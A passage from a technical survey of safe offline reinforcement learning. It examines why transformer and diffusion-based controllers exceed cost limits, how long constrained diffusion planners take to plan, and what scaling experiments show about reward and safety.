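In a smaller test on DroneRun, Liu and colleagues trained the Constrained Decision Transformer on logs with up to 2% of such outliers, using one of two protections. When the relabelling step chose at random among trajectories near the frontier, costs ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 on the clean log. When a filter deleted trajectories from sparse regions of the log, the cost stayed below 1 until the share of outliers reached 2%, when it was 1.32. Every run used a protection, so the test does not show how much either one helped. Both also rely on lucky trajectories being rare. They would help little against a gamble that succeeds nine times in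 ten, because most of the recorded gambles would look safe.

### Changing the request

Liu and colleagues raised the reward target given to already trained networks while keeping the cost target fixed. They tested networks trained with and without the relabelled copies. In both cases the reward rose and then levelled off. The cost stayed within the limit for networks trained with the copies, but for the others it kept rising even after the reward had levelled off, and eventually exceeded the limit.

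This is the clearest evidence that conditioning can cause violations, since changing a single number in the input made the same model unsafe. It fits Bai and colleagues' argument that training a model to match both a target return and a cost limit hides the difference between a goal and a limit.

Liu and colleagues also held the reward target fixed and requested cost limits above any cost in the log. They compared the Constrained Decision Transformer with a simple imitator that receives only the state and the episode's total cost. When the limit was within the range of logged costs, both methods adapted to it to some extent. When the limit was above that range, the imitator's cost rose sharply on CarRun and its reward fell on the other tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer's cost levelled off below the requested limit, and its reward did not fall.

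The two models differ in too many ways to show which part of the Constrained Decision Transformer is responsible. Limits above the recorded range are also easier to satisfy than limits below it. If the highest-cost recorded trajectory has a cost of 80 and a user allows 100, a model that behaves as if the limit were 80 stays within the limit. A limit below the cost of the lowest-cost recorded trajectory would require behaviour with no example in the log.

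### Changing the cost labels

Boundary-to-Region discards every trajectory over the limit and raises the cost labels of the rest so that they all start at the limit. Su and colleagues removed these steps one at a time on nine DSRL tasks.

When the unsafe trajectories were kept, costs rose and varied more between seeds, notably on CarCircle and HopperVelocity. The reward sometimes rose slightly. This agrees with the reduced-log test.

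Discarding the unsafe trajectories without changing the labels raised costs on nearly every task and left the reward the same. The model often exceeded the cost limit, for example on BallRun, CarCircle and AntVelocity. Every trajectory it had trained on was within the limit, so unsafe examples cannot explain these violations.

In DSRL, plain imitation of safe trajectories, which uses no targets, had costs of only 0.84 on CarCircle and 0.29 on AntVelocity. Giving a model targets may therefore have made it less safe, but this evidence is only suggestive because the comparison is between different networks in different papers.

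Su and colleagues also replaced their relative position encoding with a standard one that marks each token's place in the sequence. The change raised costs and lowered rewards on CarCircle, HopperVelocity and one of the easy driving tasks. Tracking a shrinking allowance therefore seems to depend on the network's design as well as on the labels.

Their comparison of four ways to raise the labels helps explain why realignment works. They tried adding a constant, multiplying the labels, spreading the unused allowance evenly, and assigning it to random steps. If a trajectory has a cost of 5 and the limit is 10, the last method picks five safe steps and labels each as if it had a cost of 1. In training, the allowance then falls by 1 at steps where nothing went wrong, which never happens at run time.

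Random spending kept costs low and rewards competitive on many tasks, which suggests that training labels don't have to match the run-time subtraction exactly. The even-spreading option did worse where costs are sparse or follow a strong pattern, as on CarCircle. Multiplication sometimes earned more reward, for example on AntVelocity, but exceeded the limit more often. All four options did better than no realignment. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting every safe trajectory at the same label, the limit, and less from the exact sequence of labels that follows.

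A simpler explanation for Boundary-to-Region's safety is that it leaves a margin. To test this, Su and colleagues gave the Constrained Decision Transformer a cost target below the true limit. The table shows the cost relative to the true limit.

| Task | Target at 70% of the limit | 80% | 90% | 100% | Boundary-to-Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
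| CarCircle | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, mean traffic | 1.85 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.63 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, dense traffic | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

On three tasks, a lower target led to a lower cost, so setting the target below the limit by a margin works there. On the medium driving task, the cost stayed at about 1.9 whatever the target, so the target apparently had no effect on the model and a margin would not help. The evidence against a simple margin therefore comes from one task. It was the only one of the four where the Constrained Decision Transformer needed fixing, and other teams' scores for the same model on that task range from well within the limit to well over it.

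### Errors that build up

Chen and colleagues argue that step-by-step generation itself causes violations, because small errors compound and total cost depends on the whole episode. In their test, a model that predicts one step at a time made larger errors as the prediction got longer. Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, which generates a whole segment at once, accumulated less error.

This applies most directly to models that feed their own predicted states back in, such as the Trajectory Transformer. The Constrained Decision Transformer receives the real state after every action instead of predicting it, so its errors build up when a slightly wrong action leads to a state that the log covers poorly. Chen and colleagues measured prediction error but not cost, so the test does not show that the extra error caused any violations.

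A less prominent result in the Constrained Decision Transformer paper is more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained plain imitators, with no reward or cost targets, on different parts of each log. One imitator learned only from trajectories with a cost close to the limit, but its normalised cost on DroneRun was 3.57, more than three times that of the behaviour it was copying. Neither conditioning nor costly training data can be the cause, so errors in imitation are the most likely explanation.

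On the other four tasks, however, the same kind of imitator had costs of 1.04, 0.86, 0.24 and 0.00. Imitation errors can thus lower the cost as well as raise it, and they may be unusually harmful on DroneRun.

### Misleading guidance

Chen and colleagues found a weak correlation between predicted and true cost, which is a problem for planners such as TREBI that rely on cost predictions for partly noisy plans. Part of this weakness is unavoidable. If the cost were proportional to a single, normally distributed number in the plan, the best possible correlation after noise is mixed in would be √ᾱ_s, which is 0.5 when ᾱ_s = 0.25 and 0.2 when ᾱ_s = 0.04. More training would not help, because the noise has hidden the information. Even a high correlation would not guarantee safety. The predictions of a network that underestimates every cost by 5 correlate perfectly with the true costs, but TREBI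 would start steering plans toward lower cost too late.

To show that poor predictions cause violations, researchers would have to improve the predictions and check whether costs fall. Chen and colleagues came closer to this by swapping the two kinds of guidance in their planner, using reward as the label and cost for the gradient. On five tasks, the normalised cost was then between 1.11 and 9.38, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 for the original planner.

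On CarRun, the exchanged version had a reward of 2.18, on a scale where the best recorded trajectory scores 1, and a cost of 3.84. Like the deterministic transformer, the planner had departed from the recorded behaviour. However, the exchange also moves reward from the gradient to the label, so it changes at least two things. A label for very high reward could have caused the violations even with a good cost gradient.

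The evidence about the reward gradient is stronger. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of both kinds of guidance on MetaDrive, with these normalised costs:

| Weight on the cost label | Weakest reward gradient | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

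In every row, a stronger reward gradient raised the cost. In the first row, the last increase more than doubled the cost but raised the reward only from 0.49 to 0.51. A heavier weight on the cost label counteracted the gradient, and only one of the 16 settings exceeded the limit.

All of these runs used the relabelled rewards, which penalise any cost in the part of the plan that the planner carries out. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues removed the relabelling. Stronger reward guidance then earned more reward but made the planner exceed the limit, whereas the planner stayed within the limit when the rewards were relabelled. Penalising cost over a longer part of the plan made the planner more cautious.

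The relabelling changes only what the reward network learns, not the diffusion model or its cost label, so the violations in this test came from the reward gradient. Removing that gradient reduced the reward, while removing cost-label guidance led to violations.

### Which tests separate the explanations

Unsafe logs and poor conditioning can act together to cause violations. An excessive reward target is dangerous largely because the log contains rewarding, unsafe behaviour for the model to imitate. The reduced-log test isolates the effect of unsafe logs and the raised-target test isolates the effect of poor conditioning, but neither measures how much the two add to each other. Su and colleagues could have measured this by removing the filtering and the realignment together, but they removed each separately.

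No test isolates accumulated error in the same way. Researchers could keep the log, network and targets unchanged, return the simulated robot to a recorded state every few steps, and see whether violations disappear.

Each method's developers ran nearly all of these experiments on it, including every ablation and the tests of changed requests. DSRL's tests of altered logs are only partly independent, because the benchmark shares its lead authors with the Constrained Decision Transformer. Other teams ran the test with stricter targets and the measurement of cost predictions, but they were proposing rival methods.

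Developers tend to tune the full version of a method more carefully than versions with parts removed, which can make a part look more important than it is. For instance, without relabelled copies, the Constrained Decision Transformer's cost depends heavily on the requested reward. In the ablation, this version had a cost score of 1.54 at the reward targets Liu and colleagues chose, but lower targets might have kept it within the limit.

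## Measurements of training and planning time

A controller that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each decision. Small feed-forward policies need less than one millisecond. Diffusion planners usually take longer than 50 milliseconds. Their published times range from about a quarter of a second for an unconstrained plan to more than eight minutes for a constrained one. The slowest planners solve an optimisation problem at many of their denoising steps, which takes far longer than running the network.

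### Counting the work

For a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors, a feed-forward policy with two hidden layers of 256 units uses 17 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 ≈ 71,000 multiplications to compute each action.

A Constrained Decision Transformer also makes one network pass per action, but over a longer input. It has four tokens for each remembered step, so a window of K steps gives n = 4K tokens. For a standard transformer with L layers and vectors of length d, one pass takes roughly

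$$L\,(12\,n\,d^2+2\,n^2 d)$$

multiplications. The first term covers the layers that process each token separately. The second covers attention, which compares every token with every other and so grows with the square of their number.

With the usual ten-step window, n is 40. If L = 3 and d = 128, a pass takes about 25 million multiplications, roughly 350 times as many as the feed-forward policy needs. Attention accounts for only 5% of them. Extending the window to 100 steps would multiply the attention term by 100 but the total by only about 14. The layers hold about 590,000 weights, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, so memory is not a problem at this size.

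These counts are a poor guide to computing time. A modern graphics processor (GPU) can do 25 million multiplications in well under a millisecond, and it often takes longer to start an operation than to carry it out. The number of passes that must run one after another is a better guide, and the transformer needs only one.

A diffusion planner needs many. Its time per plan is roughly

$$S\,(p\,t_{\text{net}}+t_{\text{opt}}),$$

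where S is the number of denoising steps, p the number of network passes per step, t_net the time for one pass and t_opt the time for any constrained optimisation. Generating N candidate plans multiplies the network's work by N, although a GPU can process many candidates side by side.

Unguided Diffuser makes one network pass per denoising step (p = 1). Classifier-free guidance makes two (p = 2), because it needs an estimate with the label and one without. A planner with 32 steps and classifier-free guidance makes 64 passes, which take 0.32 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. Classifier guidance adds a gradient calculation through a second network. DiRecT makes two passes at each step where it corrects the plan, one to take the denoising step and one to predict the clean plan.

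A controller has more time to plan if it carries out several actions from each plan. At 20 actions a second, a controller that uses four actions per plan has 200 milliseconds to produce the next one, provided it can compute while the robot moves.

### Planning times in two mazes

Giaretta and colleagues timed their planners in the two mazes with added obstacles. Each trial used a single plan of 384 steps. The networks ran on one NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000 GPU, and the general-purpose solver IPOPT handled the optimisation problems on a CPU.

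| Planner | Denoising steps | Broad maze, seconds | Multiple of Diffuser | Narrow maze, seconds | Multiple of Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Guidance | 32 | 3.6 | 12 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Constrained Diffusers, augmented Lagrangian | 256 | 5.7 | 18 | 6.0 | 19 |
| DiRecT | 32 | 17.7 | 56 | 98.1 | 306 |
| Projection | 32 | 46.4 | 147 | 112.9 | 352 |
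| SafeDiffuser | 256 | 149.0 | 471 | 509.9 | 1,588 |

The three fastest planners nearly always hit an obstacle. DiRecT, the only planner that was safe in more than 90% of runs, took 56 times as long as Diffuser in the broad maze and 306 times as long in the narrow one.

The table makes SafeDiffuser look slower than it has to be, because it ran 256 denoising steps and DiRecT ran only 32. Each SafeDiffuser step took 0.58 seconds in the broad maze and 2.0 seconds in the narrow one. At the same time per step, a 32-step version would take about 19 seconds in the broad maze, which is close to DiRecT, and about 64 seconds in the narrow one, which is faster than DiRecT, though its plans might be worse.

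DiRecT and projection ran their optimisation only in the second half of denoising, 16 times per plan. Excluding the network's time, each of DiRecT's optimisations took about 1.1 seconds in the broad maze and 6.1 in the narrow one, compared with 2.9 and 7.0 for projection. Each of SafeDiffuser's quadratic programs took less time than either method's optimisation, but SafeDiffuser solved 256 of them.

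Solver times are also hard to predict. Moving from the broad maze to the narrow one multiplied the times of the three planners that use IPOPT by 2.4 to 5.6, but barely changed those of the other three. Within the broad maze, projection took 46 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 11 seconds. A controller with a fixed deadline has to allow for the slowest case, so average times understate how hard the deadline is to meet.

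### Planning times for a robot arm

The robot-arm test used much shorter plans of 16 steps, and the controller carried out four actions before replanning. Unconstrained Diffuser took 0.22 seconds per plan, DiRecT 0.69, projection 1.4, the augmented Lagrangian method 4.2, guidance 6.6 and SafeDiffuser 18.9. Guidance, the fastest constrained method in the mazes, was the second slowest here. DiRecT took about three times as long as Diffuser and was safe in every run.

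At 20 actions a second, four actions last 200 milliseconds. Diffuser takes slightly longer than that to plan, at 224 milliseconds, and DiRecT takes more than 600 milliseconds. A typical run of 63 actions needs 16 plans, which take DiRecT 11 seconds to compute and SafeDiffuser five minutes.

Simple constraints take less time to enforce. In the block-pushing test with a speed limit, which ran on a machine with A100 GPUs, sampling took 0.14 seconds without a constraint, 0.37 seconds with DiRecT and 0.49 seconds with projection. Here DiRecT replaced the full solver with one gradient calculation and one projection per denoising step.

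### The price of a constraint at each step

In *Constrained Diffusers*, Zhang and colleagues report the time for one denoising step rather than for a whole plan. The table converts their figures to milliseconds.

| Task | Diffuser | Primal–dual | Augmented Lagrangian | Projection | SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 120.8 |
| Large maze | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 221.9 |
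| Hopping robot | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 930.5 | 930.7 |
| Swimming robot | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 904.9 | 930.1 |
| Ball with a moving obstacle | 9.6 | 13 | 21 | 26 | not tested |

On the first four tasks, the two multiplier methods increased the time per step by 4% to 32%, because they need only the gradient of the constraint. SafeDiffuser took 76 to 358 times as long as Diffuser. Projection varied the most, from less than three times as long as Diffuser on the ball task, where Zhang and colleagues had a formula for the nearest allowed point, to 358 times as long on the hopping robot.

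At these speeds, 256 SafeDiffuser steps in the large maze would take about 57 seconds. Giaretta and colleagues measured 149 and 510 seconds in versions of the same maze with different obstacles and an added model of the ball's motion. The two sets of timings agree better for the augmented Lagrangian method. Their run of that method took 5.7 seconds, including 200 extra updates at the last step, or about 12 milliseconds per update. That is 1.3 times as long as a Diffuser step, the same ratio that Zhang and colleagues found in the large maze.

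Projection takes more computation than the augmented Lagrangian method to satisfy the constraints exactly in the plan, but it did not make the robots safer in these tests. On the hopping robot, projection produced plans with no violations, while the augmented Lagrangian method left small ones. When the robot acted, it violated the constraint 0.29% of the time with projection and 0.09% with the augmented Lagrangian method, compared with 4.8% for unconstrained Diffuser. On the ball task, the rates were 26% for projection and 1.6% for the augmented Lagrangian method. These are averages over ten random environments, so the small difference on the hopping robot could be chance, but the difference on the ball task is large.

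The adapted augmented Lagrangian planner in Giaretta and colleagues' mazes needed little computing time but was almost never safe. Its speed is therefore well established, but its safety seems to depend heavily on the task.

### Transformers and planners with a cost limit

Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion makes only 2.1 decisions a second on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, even though it solves no optimisation problem, and TREBI makes 1.1. To act 20 times a second, a controller would have to carry out at least ten actions from each Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion plan and at least 19 from each TREBI plan.

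The transformer methods avoid this delay because they make one pass per action. This includes RCDT, in which Bai and colleagues add two critics, because the deployed controller uses only the transformer. The critics do make training require more computation. Double Q-learning trains two networks for each critic, and each network has a copy, so training involves eight networks in addition to the transformer.

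Training a transformer takes more computation than training a small policy. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the training settings for several methods. The Constrained Decision Transformer and the value-based methods BCQ-Lag and CPQ all trained for 100,000 updates. Each update used 2,048 sequences for the transformer and 512 single steps for the other two. With ten-step sequences, the transformer processes 40 times as many recorded steps as either of the others, counting repeats.

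Boundary-to-Region needs a separate training run for each cost limit. Training on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark with three seeds and three limits therefore takes 342 runs, compared with 114 for a method that covers every limit with one model. For a company that deploys one robot with one limit, both methods need the same number of runs.

### Diffuser against two small policies

*What's the Point of Diffusion Planning in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Lo, 2025), a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, compared the computing time and performance of Diffuser and two simpler methods. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) learns value estimates from the log and extracts a small policy from them. Recursive Skip-Step Planning (RSP) uses small networks to predict a state 32 steps ahead and then choose an action that leads towards it. All three ran on A100 GPUs. Scores are scaled so that 100 is an expert's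 performance.

| | Diffuser | RSP | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 8 hours | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time per decision | 1.8 seconds | under 1 millisecond | under 1 millisecond |
| Ant in a maze, first dataset | 27.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Ant in a maze, second dataset | 28.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| Hopping robot, medium data | 70.8 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert data | 107.1 | 109.8 | 58.3 |

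Diffuser took 60 times as long to train as IQL and 160 times as long as RSP, and it took more than 1,800 times as long to make each decision. It scored less than half as much as either IQL or RSP in the mazes, where a controller must join parts of different trajectories over a long route. It did better on the hopping robot, but RSP matched it on the mixed data.

The scores are less certain than the timings. Lo trained Diffuser only twice because of the computation required, and the other two methods eight times. IQL's score of 58.3 on the mixed hopping data is far below the published 91.5, which suggests a problem with the IQL implementation. The methods also ran in different code libraries, which affects speed but is very unlikely to explain a 1,800-fold difference.

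Lo suggests that the weak maze results come from Diffuser's network and not from diffusion itself. The network repeatedly shrinks the plan to a coarser version, which links distant parts of it and may lead the model to memorise whole trajectories. If so, more denoising steps would add computation without improving the plans.

None of Lo's tests had a cost limit, so they show the price of planning and not its value for safety.

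### Faster planners

Researchers have mostly tried to speed up diffusion by reducing the number of network passes, which helps when the network takes most of the time. In DiRecT's narrow maze, the network takes roughly half a second out of 98 seconds. Removing every pass would save less than 1%, so speeding up that planner requires a faster solver.

Giaretta and colleagues wrote a custom GPU solver for their multi-robot tests because IPOPT runs on a CPU and cannot easily handle many plans at once. Their solver approximates the collision constraints by convex ones around the current plan, solves that easier problem and repeats. Optimising at only half of the denoising steps, as in the mazes, also roughly halves the time spent in the solver.

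Better samplers can reduce the number of steps a guided planner needs. Guo and colleagues cite two, DDIM and DPM-Solver, and put the practical minimum at about ten steps. Going from 32 steps to ten would cut Diffuser's planning time in the maze from 0.32 to about 0.1 seconds. That would still be too slow for a 50-millisecond deadline, but fast enough for a controller that carries out two or more actions per plan.

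Fewer steps also leave fewer chances to correct a violation. In SafeDiffuser, a planned state that only just meets the barrier condition keeps a fraction 1 − a of its violation at each step. Shrinking a violation from 0.4 to below 0.01 takes 36 steps with a = 0.1 and six with a = 0.5. A ten-step planner therefore needs a to be at least about 0.31, which means larger and more abrupt changes to the plan. Multiplier methods have a similar problem because the penalty on violations takes several steps to build up. DiRecT and projection can still satisfy the constraint at the last step, but may have to move the plan further to do so.

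In a warm start, the planner shifts its previous plan forward by the actions already carried out, adds a moderate amount of noise and denoises from there. Starting at the eighth noise level instead of the 32nd takes a quarter of the steps. But a little noise mostly preserves the old route. If the old route runs along the left side of a corridor and a new obstacle blocks that side, the planner may not find the route on the right.

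Coarse-to-fine planners first generate widely spaced states and then fill in the steps between them. Generating one state in eight reduces a 384-step plan to 48 states, but the wider gaps leave more room for an obstacle between two safe states. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.8 metres between states 0.4 seconds apart, so a pillar half a metre wide could fit between them. The planner therefore has to check the constraint again after filling in the steps. Latent planners, which generate a compressed plan, have to decode it before they can check it against obstacles.

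Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the original's many-pass output in one or a few passes. Flow matching trains a network to move samples from noise to data along paths that a planner can follow in fewer steps. Both could make an unconstrained planner much faster. But a one-pass planner has no intermediate steps at which to guide or correct the plan. It can apply a constraint only at the end, which was the less safe option in the multi-robot tests.

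### DRCORL: diffusion only in training

In Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning (DRCORL), Guo and colleagues train a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions, then use it to train a small Gaussian policy with two hidden layers of 256 units. Only the small policy controls the robot, so the deployed controller does no denoising.

The diffusion model keeps the small policy close to the recorded behaviour. When training for reward, DRCORL adjusts the policy's action a in state s in the direction

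$$\nabla_a Q_r(s,a)+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_a\log\mu(a\mid s),$$

where Q_r is the estimated reward and μ is the distribution of recorded actions. The first part seeks reward, and the second pulls the action towards those common in the log. A diffusion network estimates exactly this second gradient, so DRCORL needs only one pass to obtain it and never has to generate an action by denoising. When training for safety, it replaces the first part with the direction that lowers the estimated cost.

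The estimated cost determines whether DRCORL follows the reward direction, the safety direction or a combination of the two. DRCORL starts with a tolerance of 20% around the cost limit and gradually reduces it to zero. With a limit of 10, it initially trains for reward alone when the estimate is below 8 and for safety alone when it is above 12. In between, it combines the two directions. If they conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. For example, if the reward direction is (2, 0) and the safety direction is (−1, 1), they become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both objectives.

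DRCORL makes its cost estimate deliberately pessimistic by training four cost critics and adding two standard deviations to their average. If the critics estimate 7, 8, 9 and 8, the average is 8, but DRCORL uses about 9.4. This reduces the risk of mistaking an unsafe policy for a safe one, though all four critics can still be wrong in the same direction.

In the conference version, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), DRCORL stayed within the cost limit on all 11 tasks reported, with normalised costs from 0.00 to 0.89. The Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limit on seven. The policy-switching method CAPS earned more reward than DRCORL on the hopping and walking tasks, with no cost. The comparison covers fewer than a third of the DSRL tasks, and the baseline scores differ between versions of the paper. On AntVelocity, the Constrained Decision Transformer's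 cost is 6.04 in the earlier version and 0.97 in the later one.

Guo and colleagues timed 1,000 inputs on the HalfCheetah task. DRCORL was faster than the Constrained Decision Transformer, TREBI and FISOR. The time axis of their plot ends at 14 seconds, so even the slowest method averaged no more than about 14 milliseconds per action. But at 1.1 decisions a second, TREBI would need 15 minutes for 1,000 decisions. The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues processed many inputs at once. In that case, their test measured how many actions a method can produce per second, and a robot would wait much longer than the average time for its next action.

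DRCORL gives up some flexibility for speed at run time. Its small policy receives only the state, so it must be retrained for a new cost limit or for a new obstacle that the state does not describe. Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL with cost limits of 10, 20 and 30, and it stayed within each.

Their theory gives little assurance about a trained policy. In one result, the policy's discounted cost is at most that of the recorded behaviour plus a term that grows as the two policies diverge. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, but the added term is at least 141 when the divergence is 0.0001, so the bound is uninformative at that divergence. If the recorded behaviour was unsafe, even a tight bound would not show that the trained policy is safe.

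### When planning time matters

A slow decision is a hazard because the system keeps moving while the controller computes. The table shows how far a car travelling at 20 metres per second would move in each of the measured times. The planners controlled other systems, so the distances only illustrate the scale of the delay.

| Controller | Seconds per plan or decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
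| RSP or IQL | under 0.001 | under 2 cm |
| Diffuser, robot-arm settings | 0.22 | 4.5 m |
| Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion | 0.48 | 9.5 m |
| DiRecT, robot-arm settings | 0.69 | 14 m |
| TREBI | 0.91 | 18 m |
| Diffuser, Lo's settings | 1.8 | 36 m |
| SafeDiffuser, robot-arm settings | 18.9 | 378 m |

This delay doesn't affect safety scores in most simulators, because the simulation normally pauses until the controller returns an action. A planner that takes a second gets the same score as one that takes a millisecond. On a real vehicle, the planner would have to predict where the vehicle will be when the plan is ready, and any error in that prediction would reduce the margin from obstacles. The measured times also come from workstation and data-centre GPUs, while a small robot usually carries a slower computer.

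Lo concludes that diffusion planning is too slow for real-time robotics, embedded computers and tasks that need frequent replanning. This is true of most of the planners measured here, but a ten-step planner with a constraint that takes little compute could meet a 200-millisecond deadline on a good GPU.

The delay matters much less when the surroundings don't change. A factory arm may repeat one movement thousands of times, so two minutes of planning adds almost no time per repetition, and an engineer can inspect the plan before the arm moves. In the maze tests, DiRecT also finished its plan before the ball moved.

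Lo also sees a possible use in tasks with several distinct solutions, such as reaching around an obstacle or over it. A diffusion model can represent both routes, but a Gaussian policy has a single peak and might aim between them, at the obstacle. Guo and colleagues chose a training objective for DRCORL that favours one solution over a blend of the two. This avoids the collision, but it leaves the deployed policy without a second route if something blocks the first.

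## Scaling experiments

Larger sequence models tend to earn more reward, up to a point, but there is no good evidence that they violate fewer safety constraints. Most scaling studies measure only reward. Those that also measure constraint violations mostly vary something other than model size, such as the number of constraints or tasks.

### Model size

Language models improve predictably as developers add parameters, training text and computing power. Decision Transformers use the same kind of network, so one might expect the same of them. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee et al., 2022) trained a single transformer on recorded play from 41 Atari games. Its scores rose steadily up to 200 million parameters, the largest size tested, while the value-based method CQL gained much less from extra size.

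More recent studies found a plateau. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, trained one transformer on 9.3 billion recorded steps from about 3,000 simulated environments, including robots, trading and video games. The model imitates specialist controllers that Kulak had trained separately for each environment. The share of environments in which it reached at least 80% of the specialist's performance rose substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters, then levelled off at 736 million. Because of memory limits, Kulak trained the largest model with a batch size of 384 instead of 1,024, so its comparison with the 308-million-parameter model is not quite even.

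*DecisionLLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a maze task. Scores generally improved as models grew from 720,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but a 3-billion-parameter model did no better. The paper attributes this to a performance ceiling on imitation, which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had nearly reached. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) tested transformers that adapt to a new task from the history in their input, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and depths from one to eight layers. Larger models did not necessarily perform better.

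None of these studies measured cost, but *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) did in a small experiment. It compared a standard Decision Transformer, which has three layers of width 128, with two larger versions, the largest of which was the size of the language model GPT-2. Cost tended to rise with model size on the PointGoal1 task, but the smallest model had the highest cost on PointPush2. Han and colleagues conclude that there may be no significant correlation between model size and cost.

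This is weak evidence either way, because the model received no cost limit. A larger network could at best have matched the safety of the logged behavior more closely. A proper test would train Constrained Decision Transformers of several sizes on the same log, give them the same cost limits, and count violations. Without such a test, the claim that violations fall with model size has no experimental support.

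Extra computation at run time did help in the same study. Before acting, the transformer generates several trajectories from the starting state, selects one that stays close to states and actions common in the log, and adds a short piece of it to its input as an example to continue. When Han and colleagues added this step to the Constrained Decision Transformer, the number of SafetyGymnasium tasks over the cost limit fell from nine of 12 to three, and average cost fell from 1.18 to 0.90. But generating 100 trajectories instead of five made no significant difference overall and raised the cost on PointGoal1.

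The procedure works only if common behaviour in the log is also safe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that its safety depends on what the log covers. If the log contained mostly reckless driving, the procedure would push the controller towards driving recklessly.

### More data and longer tasks

Extra data raises reward more reliably than extra parameters do. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for offline reinforcement learning?* (Bhargava et al., 2023) found that five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average Atari score by 2.5, and that the model needs more data than CQL to become competitive. In the maze task of *DecisionLLM*, scores rose steadily as the training set grew from 130,000 to 400,000 samples.

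On long tasks, even very large datasets may not be enough. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park and colleagues trained offline methods on up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, and many stopped improving well short of solving the tasks. Methods that shortened the effective horizon, for example by learning values over many steps at once or by choosing intermediate goals, made much better use of the data.

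The horizon matters because value-based methods pass estimates backwards one step at a time, and each pass can add an error. If every pass adds a bias of 0.01, the estimate can be off by 10 over 1,000 steps, but by only 0.2 if each pass covers 50 steps. More data reduces random error but not necessarily this bias. Park and colleagues measured task success, not cost, but an error of 10 would be worrying in a cost estimate because it is as large as some of the limits in use.

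Decision Transformers do not pass estimates backwards, and Bhargava and colleagues found them preferable to CQL as tasks got longer. However, they struggle when few long trajectories are good from beginning to end. If a task has ten stages and the recorded controllers handle each stage well and safely half the time, independently of the others, only one trajectory in 1,024 is good throughout, on average. A log of 1,000 trajectories then has about one complete example, and a log of 10,000 has about ten. About half of the individual stages are still good in either log, so a method that could join good stages from different trajectories would have plenty to learn from.

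Stitching therefore affects how well a method scales. A method that copies whole trajectories needs exponentially more data as the number of stages grows, while one that stitches needs good examples of each stage and of the transitions between them. Recording more trajectories from the same controllers does not change either requirement. Data from a controller that is good at a neglected stage could help far more.

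The few tests of data quantity that measured constraint cost only partly support this. Costs were usually higher with less data, but not on every task.

### Planning further ahead

A diffusion planner can generate a longer plan by producing a larger grid of numbers, but it needs training examples of that length. If the log contains routes from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, a planner trained on complete routes has no example of the full journey. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with hierarchy, composition and tree search.

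*Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) uses one diffusion model to generate widely spaced subgoals and another to fill in the movement between them. Each model handles a short sequence, but the first still has to learn which subgoals follow one another over the whole route. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo et al., 2025) removes that requirement by training a model only on short segments. At run time, the model generates several overlapping segments together, conditioning each on its neighbours so that the ends meet. It can therefore produce the route from A to C even though no recorded trajectory covers it.

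Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (Yoon et al., 2025) adds tree search to diffusion planning. It divides the plan into blocks and treats each partly denoised plan as a node in the tree. From a node, it can generate the next block with more or less guidance, then roughly complete the rest in a few large denoising steps to estimate the plan's quality. The search spends more time on branches that score well. In long mazes, its plans improved with extra computing time, while those of ordinary diffusion planners improved little.

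These tests measured whether the planner reached its goal, not whether it respected a cost limit. One could add a limit by discarding every branch with a predicted cost above it. This works if the constraint is a known obstacle, because the planner can check each branch exactly. A learned cost predictor is more dangerous, because a wider search is more likely to find a plan whose cost it underestimates. Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 16, the limit is 10, and the predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A single plan has a 2.3% chance of passing the check. With 100 candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 90%, and the planner would then carry out an unsafe plan.

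Joining segments creates another safety problem because a total cost limit applies to the whole route. Two segments that are each within a limit of 10 can have a combined cost of 20. A composed planner therefore has to divide the limit among its segments, and a fixed division leaves some of it unused whenever a segment needs less than its share.

### The design of the planner

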